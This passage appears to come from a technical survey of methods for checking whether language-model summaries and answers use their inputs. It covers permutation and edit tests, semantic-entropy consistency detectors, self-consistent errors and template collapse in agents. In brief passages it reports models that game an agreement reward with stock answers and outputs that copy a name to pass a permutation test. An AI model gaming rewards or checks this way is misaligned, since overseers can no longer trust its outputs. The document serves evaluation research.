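The method is also limited as a test of grounding, because the score shows whether a summary agrees with a fact in the source but not whether the writer took the fact from there. The models doing the scoring had written none of the summaries. The complete ones were the dataset's own references, and the versions with omissions were edited copies. If a model had guessed a contract's value correctly, its summary would become less probable when the value in the source changed, just as a grounded summary would. To detect the guess, the tester has to give the edited contract to the model that wrote the summary and see whether it writes the new value.

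### Choosing what to edit

Edits made by software often read badly. Longpre and colleagues altered passages by replacing the answer with a random one of the same type, and people judged 84% of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. A model may ignore an awkward edit because it resembles a typing error, or change its output because of the awkwardness rather than the new fact. Making an equally awkward edit to an irrelevant sentence helps to separate the effect of the awkwardness from that of the fact, because a model that uses the right fact should respond much more to the edit that changes it.

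A summary also has to leave things out, so an unchanged output isn't always a fault. The summary of a long contract needn't change, for example, when the supplier's fax number does. Karkehabadi and colleagues let the user choose which facts to change. The safest choices are facts that the instructions ask for by name or that the summary already states. If a summary gives a contract's value, and a new summary repeats the old figure after the tester has changed it everywhere in the contract, the model is either ignoring the contract or misreading it. The same reasoning applies to agents, where the tester can alter a tool's result.

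The hardest outputs to catch are those that copy a name from the input and invent the rest. A model might copy the vendor's name from each contract and invent a plausible description and a price. Its summaries would all be different, each would match its own contract best in a permutation test that counted names, and swapping the vendor's name would change the output as it should. Removing names before scoring the pairs makes the permutation test harder to pass this way. A more direct check is to keep the name and edit the price, the dates and the description one at a time, since a model that copies only the name will not respond to any of these edits.

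## Asking the same question again: consistency detectors, 2023 to 2026

A tester can also run the model several times on the same input. In detectors based on this idea, agreement among the outputs is reassuring, whereas in the earlier tests it was usually a warning sign.

### Why agreement can be a good sign

If a language model has learned a firm answer to a question, it gives that answer nearly all the probability, so repeated runs agree. If it hasn't, it still writes something fluent, but the probability is spread over many plausible guesses, so the runs differ. Questions usually have one right answer and many wrong ones, so separate guesses seldom land on the same mistake.

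Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a mathematics model without using any correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the training rewarded those whose final answer matched the most common one. At its best, the trained model was about twice as accurate as the original on problems from three mathematics competitions. On two of the three training sets, the method worked about as well as training with the correct answers, so the most common answer was probably a good guide to the correct one. However, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, cite studies in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as correct ones.

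The best-known early detector of this kind is SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023. It checks a passage in four steps:

1. Give the model the same prompt again several times, to get more passages on the same subject.
2. Compare each sentence of the original passage with the new passages.
3. Give the sentence a worse score the less the new passages support it.
4. Average the sentence scores to get a score for the whole passage.

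Manakul and colleagues tested the method on short biographies written by GPT-3, after labelling the sentences by hand as accurate or inaccurate. It found inaccurate sentences better than the methods they compared it with, and it needed neither the correct facts nor access to the model's internal workings.

### Entropy over meanings

Repeated answers can differ in wording but not in meaning, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers before measuring how much they vary:

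1. Ask the model the same question ten times, changing only the random seed.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. Another language model makes this judgement.
3. Find each group's share of the answers and calculate the entropy of the shares.

This is the simpler of their two versions. The other also uses the probabilities the model gave its answers, but performed about equally well.

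One of their examples asks for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose that five of ten answers say G12C in various wordings, four say G12D and one names a different protein. The semantic entropy is then

0.5 × log₂(1/0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(1/0.4) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.50 + 0.53 + 0.33 = 1.36 bits

The semantic entropy of ten answers would be 0 if they all had the same meaning and 3.32 bits, the maximum, if each had a different meaning.

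Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions. They scored the detectors by AUROC (called AUC in earlier sections), which here is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a lower score means the detector tends to rate wrong answers as less suspicious than correct ones. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

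Longer texts need an extra step, because one good biography of a person may describe their family and another their career. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and asked those questions repeatedly. Summaries have the same problem, since two good summaries of a contract may select different facts.

They said the method targets answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and does not help with a mistake that the model learned in training and makes every time. But *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate for medical use and treats agreement between answers as a sign that an answer is more trustworthy. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, interprets low semantic entropy as "suggesting factual grounding". That interpretation can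 be badly wrong when a model is supposed to use a document.

### Four combinations of agreement and sameness

Sameness means opposite things in consistency detectors and cross-input tests because the two methods vary different things. A consistency detector runs the same document with different random seeds, so agreement means that chance has little effect on the output. In a cross-input test the document changes, and sameness suggests that the model's output depends little on it. Both can be true of the same system. Semantic entropy estimates the H(Z|X) term of the entropy identity for a single input, with outputs grouped by meaning, and does not measure I(X;Z).

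The table shows the four possible combinations for a system that processes contracts.

| Within-input agreement | Cross-input sameness | Example | Consistency detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Reads each contract's value correctly on every run | Passes it |
| High | High | Gives the same stock summary for every contract | Passes it |
| Low | Low | Invents a new value on every run | Flags it |
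| Low | High | Picks one of four stock summaries at random | Flags it |

"High" and "low" here are relative to what the task requires. The system with four stock summaries has a rate of 25% both for repeated summaries of one contract, where that is low, and for summaries of different contracts, where it is high.

The system with a single stock summary gets a perfect score on a consistency check. Ten runs on any contract produce ten copies, which form one group with an entropy of 0. A summariser that does use the contract, but chooses slightly different facts each time, will probably score worse. Taking more samples makes no difference. If the VA's tool had returned $34 million every time it reread the 1,100 contracts, a consistency detector would have passed all of those entries, but sorting the column of values would have exposed them.

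Consistency detectors are more useful where counting repeated answers fails. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose images they had not attached, its diagnoses were varied enough to resemble the normal mix of diagnoses at a clinic. Asking repeatedly about the same patient would have exposed the problem, because the diagnosis would have kept changing.

Some errors escape both tests. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, asked a model three times which sport Masahito Noto plays. It answered "baseball" every time, but the correct answer is football. Repeating the question didn't reveal the error, and a list of answers about different athletes would look normal.

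### Training a model to agree with itself

Shafayat and colleagues' experiment also produced a model that passed a consistency check with a stock answer. On their largest training set, the model's accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while its agreement with itself suddenly rose. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model can earn the maximum reward for agreement by giving the same response to every input.

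Whether a detector would flag this depends on what it compares. The random text differed from run to run, so agreement between whole responses would be low. But detectors for mathematics usually compare only the final answers, which would agree almost perfectly.

Rahman and colleagues found the same failure in a smaller model that they trained on science questions. One question was about preparing a sugar solution, and another asked for the maximum speed of a wheel. The model reached the correct results in its reasoning, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k, but gave 0 as the final answer to both. Every run gave 0, so both answers got a perfect score for agreement.

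Developers seldom train summarisers this way, so these cases don't show how common stock answers are in ordinary use. But an operator who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the most consistent outputs is also selecting for agreement, and could choose a prompt that makes the model ignore the document.

### Wrong answers that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied self-consistent errors, wrong answers that a model repeats every time it gets the same question. They first recorded the answer each model gave with randomness turned off. If that answer was wrong, they turned randomness on and sampled 15 more. They counted the error as self-consistent only if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and as inconsistent otherwise.

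The study tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the total. If this pattern continues, consistency detectors will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well several detectors distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the set of science questions. The probes are the same kind used in the work on mirages.

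| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Average log-probability of the answer | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Probe on the model itself | 0.925 | 0.792 |
| Probes on the model and a second model | 0.941 | 0.866 |

The large fall in AUROC from 0.882 to 0.461 follows largely from how the errors are defined. If a model has already given the same wrong answer 16 times, another ten samples will usually agree, so their semantic entropy will be close to 0. Correct answers can't score much lower than that, and some will score higher because they vary a little. An AUROC of about 0.5 or less is therefore almost inevitable.

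The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't measure agreement between samples, yet they also did worse on self-consistent errors. Even the score for the probe on the model itself fell from 0.925 to 0.792, so these errors are harder to distinguish from correct answers inside the model as well as in its outputs.

All of these were factual questions asked without documents. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the accompanying passages from their models because the models made too few mistakes when they had them. The results therefore apply to ungrounded summaries only by analogy. A model that always says "baseball" and a model that gives every contract the same summary would both get a low semantic entropy, but the first may have learned a false fact, while the second may have failed to use the contract. The summary is easier to check, because the tester can edit the contract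 or swap it for another.

### Asking a second model

Different models may make different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same errors consistently. Tan and colleagues used this in what they call a cross-model probe. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe uses the verifier's internal state to estimate whether the answer is wrong. They then combine this with the score from a probe on the first model:

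score = (1 − λ) × score from first model + λ × score from verifier

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1 and was set to the value that worked best on a separate set of questions. Adding the verifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.792 to 0.866 (bottom row of the table).

Some of the gain may come from using a verifier that knows more. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on that model scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a verifier with 3 billion parameters raised this only to between 0.836 and 0.845, while adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone scored 0.874, so Qwen2.5-7B's internal state added only 0.005.

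The 9.6% overlap is also hard to generalize from, because it comes from one pair of models, and the second was five times larger than the first and probably got many of the questions right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) considers only the questions that both models in a pair get wrong. It estimates that on HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, typical pairs give the same wrong answer to about 60% of these questions, with a higher rate for more accurate models. A second model can therefore catch many errors by answering correctly, but it is less reliable on questions that are hard for both.

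Training the probes also requires answers marked as right or wrong, which an operator often doesn't have. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) avoids this by measuring how low a probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, this measure predicted errors better than the first model's own entropy for 12 of 15 pairs of models. The check takes little compute because the second model doesn't have to generate any text, but it can miss mistakes that both models share.

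### How common the blind spot is

Estimates vary widely, partly because researchers define repetition differently. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's hallucinations were identical in all ten runs. It proposes training models to give more varied answers when they are uncertain, so that a detector can pick up the variation.

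Darshan and colleagues used a looser definition, counting an error as repeated if at least two of three answers agreed. Between 16% and 77% of errors were repeated, depending on the model and the questions. Whether an error was repeated depended heavily on the model, not just on whether the question was misleading. Two of the models, LLaDA and Dream, both failed on 347 questions. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17.

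Disagreement between the three answers distinguished varying errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, but repeated errors with only 0.34 to 0.55. Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly circular, because they had used agreement to sort the errors. When they used other measures of how much the full responses differed, the gap shrank but remained in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Those measures still compared the same three responses, so they were not fully independent.

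A stricter test used only information from within a single run. The researchers tracked how confidently LLaDA and Dream settled on their answers. Both are diffusion models, which build a text by filling in hidden words over many steps. Repeated errors were again harder to detect, although the difference was statistically significant on only one of Dream's three datasets. But the AUROC for repeated errors rose to between 0.60 and 0.79, so information from within a run can help detect some of the errors that agreement misses.

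A model can also repeat itself so often that agreement stops being informative. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers from a chat-tuned model to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. Semantic entropy is then 0 whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC on those questions was 0.5, the same as chance. The uncertainty in the model's choice of individual tokens did only slightly better, at 0.603.

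The 40% figure depends on how the answers are grouped. Liu counted answers as the same if they shared enough pairs of neighbouring words, but using another model to compare their meanings gave 79%. The figure also depends on the model tested. In a separate comparison, the chat version of Qwen3-14B gave only one group of answers for 28.5% of questions, against 1.0% for the version without chat training. The figure was 5.5% for a small Llama chat model and 1.0% for a Mistral one. More random sampling helped little, since 38% of questions still produced a single group at the highest setting Liu tried.

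Long answers can also hide errors because a model treats a claim it has invented as part of the text to continue, and may become more confident about the next invention. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared the first unsupported claim in a run with the unsupported claims that followed it. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims. These outnumbered first claims by nearly four to one overall, but only by about two to one in the largest model. The same could happen in a summary that invents a contract value and then describes a plausible payment schedule to match.

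### What disagreement still shows

Consistency detectors remain good at catching answers that a model makes up. Their high scores on errors that vary between runs are useful because testers can run the detectors without knowing the correct answers. The detectors should also help with documents. If a contract contains several dollar amounts and the model picks a different one on each run, repeating the request will expose the problem even though every amount comes from the contract.

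Disagreement doesn't always mean an error. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when a television service had launched, some answers gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others only the year. The detector put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. A tester who needs only the year should group the answers by year.

Ten samples can also miss real variation. If a model gives a different answer 10% of the time, ten runs have about a 35% chance of missing it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of these methods, still describes semantic entropy as foundational but notes that estimates from samples tend to be too low. Taking more samples reduces this problem but doesn't help when the model's answer never changes.

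Rephrasing the question catches some of those answers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear under rephrasing from errors that recur in every phrasing. It calls the recurring ones "confabulations", which is almost the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word. Detectors may also respond to whether an answer stays the same across phrasings. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that the scores of several common detectors distinguished stable answers from changeable ones much better than they distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

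## Why models repeat themselves: explanations from 2015 to 2026

A model may repeat itself because it isn't using its input, because it tends towards safe wording, because training has narrowed its style, or because the inputs call for the same answer. These causes affect the outputs differently, so a tester can often tell them apart.

### Safe replies

In the mid-2010s, chatbots built on neural networks often replied "I don't know" whatever the user had written. Li, Galley and colleagues studied this in a model trained on film subtitles (*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, 2015). "I don't know", "Oh my god" and two other stock phrases made up 32% of its replies, although only 0.45% of the training sentences contained "I don't know".

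Li and colleagues attributed the repetition to the way the model chose its replies. It returned the reply T with the highest probability given the message S, written log p(T|S) in log form. Suppose that 10% of people asked for their name reply "I don't know", and the other 90% are spread evenly over 100 names. Each name has a probability of 0.9%. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly will still reply "I don't know" every time, because no single name is as likely.

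Their remedy was to subtract a penalty for replies that are common whatever the message:

score = log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

Here p(T) is the probability of the reply without any message, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the calculation for two replies to "what is your name". The first column of figures gives average log-probabilities per token from the paper. The second column is made up for illustration.

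| Reply | Given the message | Without the message | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know. | −0.91 | −1.0 | −0.41 | 0.09 |
| My name is Robert. | −1.55 | −2.5 | −0.30 | 0.95 |

Without a penalty, "I don't know" scores highest, but the specific reply overtakes it once λ exceeds about 0.43. With λ = 1, the score measures how much more likely the message makes the reply, and its average over messages and replies is the mutual information I(X;Z). *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains the same idea in reverse, saying that the question is hard to guess from "I don't know" because that reply can answer almost any question.

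Li and colleagues used the new score only to choose replies, without retraining the model. The penalty also lowered the score of ordinary fluent wording, so one version applied it only to the first few words. On film dialogue, this version produced nearly five times as many distinct word pairs for the same amount of text, and its BLEU score rose from 1.28 to 1.74 out of 100. Another version reranked a long list of candidates by how well the message could be predicted from each one. Human judges slightly preferred its replies to the original model's, though they were told to favour specific replies.

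More varied replies didn't always fit the message better. Given "I'm losing my grip", the original model wrote "I don't know what you are talking about" and the adjusted one wrote "I'm the only one in the world".

The original model had also produced specific replies, but it ranked them lower. A stock reply therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to process the message. Similarly, if a summariser always picks the most likely wording and is unsure of a contract's details, it could write a vague sentence that would fit any contract.

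### One default for unfamiliar inputs

The strongest reason to treat sameness as a warning comes from research on inputs unlike a network's training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less familiar, predictions often move towards a single value. This value is close to the best constant prediction, the one that would give the lowest average error on the training data if the network could not see its inputs:

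best constant = the f that minimises (1/N) × Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the correct answer for training example i, N is the number of examples and L measures the error. The network drifts towards the best baseline that ignores the input and always gives the same output.

They tested this on eight datasets, using three measures of error. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, they trained a small separate model to tell those inputs apart from the training data. The easier they were to tell apart, the closer the network's predictions generally came to the best constant.

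Each layer of a network multiplies the incoming signal by learned weights and usually adds fixed numbers called biases. The researchers' explanation is that signals from unfamiliar inputs match the weights less well, so they shrink from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. For two image networks, the researchers calculated the output with the signal at a late layer set to zero, and it closely matched the best constant.

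A model can fall back on a default without always giving the same answer. Suppose 60% of the contracts in a training set have the label "keep" and 40% "cancel". For an ordinary classifier, the best constant prediction is a 60% probability of "keep". If the classifier falls back on that prediction for unfamiliar contracts, a system that always takes the likelier label would mark them all "keep", while one that picks at random according to the probabilities would return a plausible mixture, even though it also ignores the contracts.

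The pattern has exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network. Only one of the datasets contained text, and none of the networks generated text. The finding therefore made it plausible that language models have default outputs, but did not show that they do.

### What a language model learns to say when unsure

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, an open language model. Developers first train such a model on a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of example questions and answers. If the model already has the relevant knowledge, fine-tuning can connect the question to the answer. If it doesn't, it can reduce its training error by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. Kang and colleagues call the resulting answer a "blind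 guess" because it is the same for every unfamiliar question.

They identified unfamiliar questions by measuring how well the model did on each one before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each of two versions of a multiple-choice dataset. In both versions, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The correct answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first version, but were half B and half C in the second. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards an even spread over the four letters and the second towards half B and half C.

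A similar experiment used trivia questions and three training sets:

- **True answers throughout:** the model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- **"I don't know" for unfamiliar questions:** the model said "I don't know" more and more often as questions became less familiar.
- **The same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned regardless of familiarity:** the model's behaviour did not vary with familiarity.

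Rewards had a similar effect. In another multiple-choice test, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also lost 3 points, but declined when there was no penalty for doing so.

The researchers changed only the labels or rewards in training, so those changes caused the differences. This is good evidence that a model which can't connect its input to an answer falls back on something it learned in training. The fallback can look confident because a model trained only on full answers has learned to give a full answer even when it is unsure. The translation model trained on a few targets shared by thousands of unrelated sentences is an extreme case.

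However, the experiments used questions without documents, so applying their results to a summariser with an unreadable file is an extrapolation. The trivia model trained on true answers also shows that a model can fall back on many different invented answers, so repetition is likely only if the fallback is concentrated on a few outputs.

Later training can narrow the range of a model's answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompted for an even spread over several options, models trained to follow instructions gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. Such a model might well give the same figure each time if it had no information about a contract's value.

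### Narrow answers to prompts the model has read

These experiments suggest that a model may repeat itself when it cannot use its input. To infer from repetition that a model is not using its input, a tester also has to know how often models repeat themselves when they do use it.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) draws on about 26,000 open-ended requests people had sent to chatbots. The researchers gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and reported results for 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the cosine similarity between responses, which is 1 for texts with identical representations and near 0 for unrelated ones. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average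 similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that similarity scores are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Pairs of responses to different requests had a typical similarity of about 0.11, but pairs that gave different ideas for the same request scored 0.70 to 0.72, because they shared a topic and a format. Between 20% and 32% of these same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61.2% of all same-request pairs in the original study, even though that study used a sampling method meant to increase variety. Answering the same request may therefore explain much of the apparent sameness, but not all of it.

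It is also unclear whether people would be more original than models. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, for example. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses for comparison, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

Researchers often attribute the narrowing to preference training, in which a model learns to produce the kind of reply that people or other models prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes one mechanism. Raters tend to prefer conventional text even when the alternatives are equally correct, so a model that learns their preferences accurately becomes more conventional. The paper adds that narrowing isn't inevitable, since some models' output varies more than the human text it should match.

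Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open because their study did not compare models before and after each stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras made that comparison in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), using Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from every stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the changes as percentages of the original model's diversity.

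| Version | Training on example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (writes out its reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

Most of the loss of diversity came before preference training, especially in the Think version, whose example answers came from only two other models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Liu's study of TruthfulQA instead found that training on examples preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. The training data may explain the difference. Preference training is therefore not the only cause, since training on example answers can also reduce diversity.

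The outputs became more alike in meaning, though not in wording. On story prompts, the Think version's score for varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A search for identical text would probably miss this kind of sameness.

These studies mostly measured within-input agreement. But earlier work cited by Karouzos and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback can also increase cross-input sameness. Character names in fiction are a simple example of such sameness. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* notes that Google's Gemma models favour the name Elara, while other models favour Elias. Researchers traced one model's tendency to write about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data. Story prompts often don't specify the hero's name, so a model can call the hero Elias each time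 and still follow the prompt.

### Same paper, different papers

A study of scientific hypotheses shows how to tell whether a model has a narrow range of ideas or is ignoring its input. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Bisht, Kumar and colleagues gave 12 models the full text of 102 research papers and asked for a new hypothesis that went beyond each paper's findings. Every model answered ten times per paper. The table gives the average cosine similarity between hypotheses.

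| Hypotheses compared | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Same paper, models from different companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

The first two rows show that the models had similar ideas about the same paper. Bisht and colleagues also estimated how many effectively different ideas each set of ten hypotheses contained. For materials science, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 ideas, and one hypothesis from each of ten models amounted to 3.6. The researchers consider this consistent with the effects of preference training, but they did not test models without it.

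The bottom row is the control that the sameness test needs, because it compares hypotheses about different papers. These were much less alike than hypotheses about the same paper, so the papers clearly influenced the output. Someone who saw only the first two rows could not tell whether the models had read each paper and reached a predictable conclusion or had produced the same hypothesis for every paper.

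Bisht and colleagues ran this comparison to check that their similarity measure could distinguish between scientific texts, but it also shows how much similarity to expect from the subject alone. Two hypotheses about different materials share some vocabulary, so a score of 0.39 isn't alarming, though 0.64 would have been.

The 0.11 that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised comes from the same kind of comparison. It is a weak standard for originality, because any answer that stays on topic will beat it. But someone testing for grounding wants to know, among other things, whether an answer stays on topic. The papers are a stricter test than unrelated chatbot requests, because they come from the same field and every model received the same instructions.

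A model could pass this control, like the permutation test, by copying a name from each paper and attaching the same prediction to every name. Removing the names, or comparing papers about the same material, would make this easier to detect.

### When outputs should be alike

Some tasks require repetition. Bisht and colleagues also gave the models descriptions of experiments and asked which hypothesis each experiment was meant to test. Similarity between different companies' models rose to 0.77 for materials science and 0.81 for biology, as one would hope when a question has a definite answer.

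Training can also make outputs more alike by removing mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a real narrowing of the correct answers by measuring how much of the loss in diversity remained among correct answers alone. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% remained, so nearly all of the loss came from removing errors. On a test of following instructions, 83% remained, so most of the loss was a real narrowing.

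*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) proposes deciding what kind of variation matters for each task before measuring it. When language models judged outputs this way, their judgments had a correlation of 0.93 with human ratings, compared with 0.81 for similarity scores and 0.67 for measures of vocabulary.

Document systems often produce similar outputs for legitimate reasons. Two contracts with the same supplier may differ only in their dates, so their summaries should be nearly identical. A required format adds the same headings to every output. Refusals and "not found" entries also repeat, and both can be correct.

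A count of refusals doesn't show whether they are correct. In the trivia experiment, two of the models were trained on equal numbers of "I don't know" labels, but only one gave that answer mainly to unfamiliar questions. A tester should check which inputs lead to refusals, for instance by opening a few files that the system refused to summarise and a few that it summarised.

### Wording or facts

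The most useful way to separate these causes is to check whether the outputs share their wording or the facts that should differ. Outputs can share one without the other. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) gives the example of a chatbot that varies between "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I haven't the foggiest", none of which contains anything about the message.

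The tester first lists the required facts that vary between documents. For maintenance contracts, these might be the equipment, the price and the end date. The tester then extracts these facts from each output and compares them separately from the rest of the text.

Suppose every summary begins "This contract provides essential maintenance services", but one then describes ceiling lifts for $35,000 and another describes boilers for $2 million. The shared opening probably comes from the model's style or the required format, and is mostly harmless. If both summaries give the same price but the contracts have different ones, the model has probably used a default or copied the wrong number, even if the summaries otherwise sound different. The model may also have invented prices that differ, which the tester can check by editing the price in a contract and seeing whether the summary changes to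 match.

If the summaries leave the facts out, the tester should check whether the text sent to the model contained them. If it did, running the same contract several times with some randomness can help find the cause. A model that merely tends toward safe wording should sometimes state the price, and state it correctly. If the model could not use the contract, it will keep leaving the price out or give prices that don't match the contract.

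## Agents whose reasoning or actions ignore the evidence, 2026

An agent writes reasoning and then acts, for example by calling a tool or changing a record. During training, the reasoning can become boilerplate that ignores the input, and a trained agent can act without the information that should have determined its action. Researchers measured both failures in 2026 and also found agents that followed their input when they should have doubted it.

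### Why developers watch entropy

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times, software gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely, which tends to make the attempts more alike. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) show that many standard training algorithms lower entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are, leaving the model with fewer approaches to try. They argue that developers should monitor and control entropy throughout training.

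The usual measure is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the tokens it writes. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) says that a rapid fall in this average can make attempts at a task so similar that training stalls. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a steeper fall is associated with worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether it is right. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. The guide recommends logging entropy from the first step.

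Entropy measured this way reflects only how much the reasoning varies for a single prompt, the H(Z|X) term of the entropy identity. Wang and colleagues found that it can stay high while the reasoning loses its connection to the prompt, a pattern they call template collapse. An agent solving box-pushing puzzles might write, in new words each time, that it should plan ahead and keep boxes out of corners. The entropy would look healthy to a developer, although nothing in the text shows which puzzle the agent was solving.

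### Matching reasoning to its prompt

To measure this connection, Wang and colleagues test how easily one can match a piece of reasoning, or trace, to the prompt that produced it. The prompt here means everything the model could see when it began the trace, including earlier observations and its own earlier reasoning. The method has three steps:

1. Take a batch of P prompts, with several traces for each.
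2. Calculate how probable the model finds each trace after every prompt in the batch, not just after its own. The model generates nothing new and only scores an existing text, token by token.
3. Compare the trace's score under its own prompt with its average over the whole batch.

For a trace Z of n tokens that came from prompt Xᵢ, the two quantities are:

matched = (1/n) × log p(Z | Xᵢ)

average = (1/n) × log [(1/P) × Σⱼ p(Z | Xⱼ)]

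Retrieval accuracy is the share of traces that are more probable under their own prompt than under any other. If the traces don't depend on their prompts, accuracy falls to chance, which is 1/P for P prompts, or 1.56% for 64. The mutual-information estimate is the matched score minus the average, taken over all traces. It is zero if the prompts make no difference.

Suppose that prompts A, B and C each have one ten-token trace. The table uses made-up natural log-probabilities. The last three columns are per token.

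| Trace from | Log-probability under A | Under B | Under C | Matched | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10.0 | −14.0 | −15.0 | −1.000 | −1.107 | 0.107 |
| B | −13.0 | −11.0 | −14.0 | −1.100 | −1.193 | 0.093 |
| C | −11.8 | −12.1 | −12.0 | −1.200 | −1.196 | −0.004 |

The traces from A and B are each most probable under their own prompts. The trace from C is boilerplate that would suit any of the three prompts, and it is slightly more probable under A than under C. Retrieval accuracy is therefore 2/3, where chance is 1/3. The mutual-information estimate is (0.107 + 0.093 − 0.004)/3, or about 0.065 nats per token, which comes to 0.65 nats (0.94 bits) over ten tokens.

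The estimate depends on the size of the batch, since its maximum is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits for three prompts and 6 bits for 64. It also depends on how similar the prompts are, since a trace is harder to match to its prompt if several prompts describe nearly the same puzzle. To follow the estimate through training, Wang and colleagues divide it by the spread of the average scores, which they smooth over successive batches.

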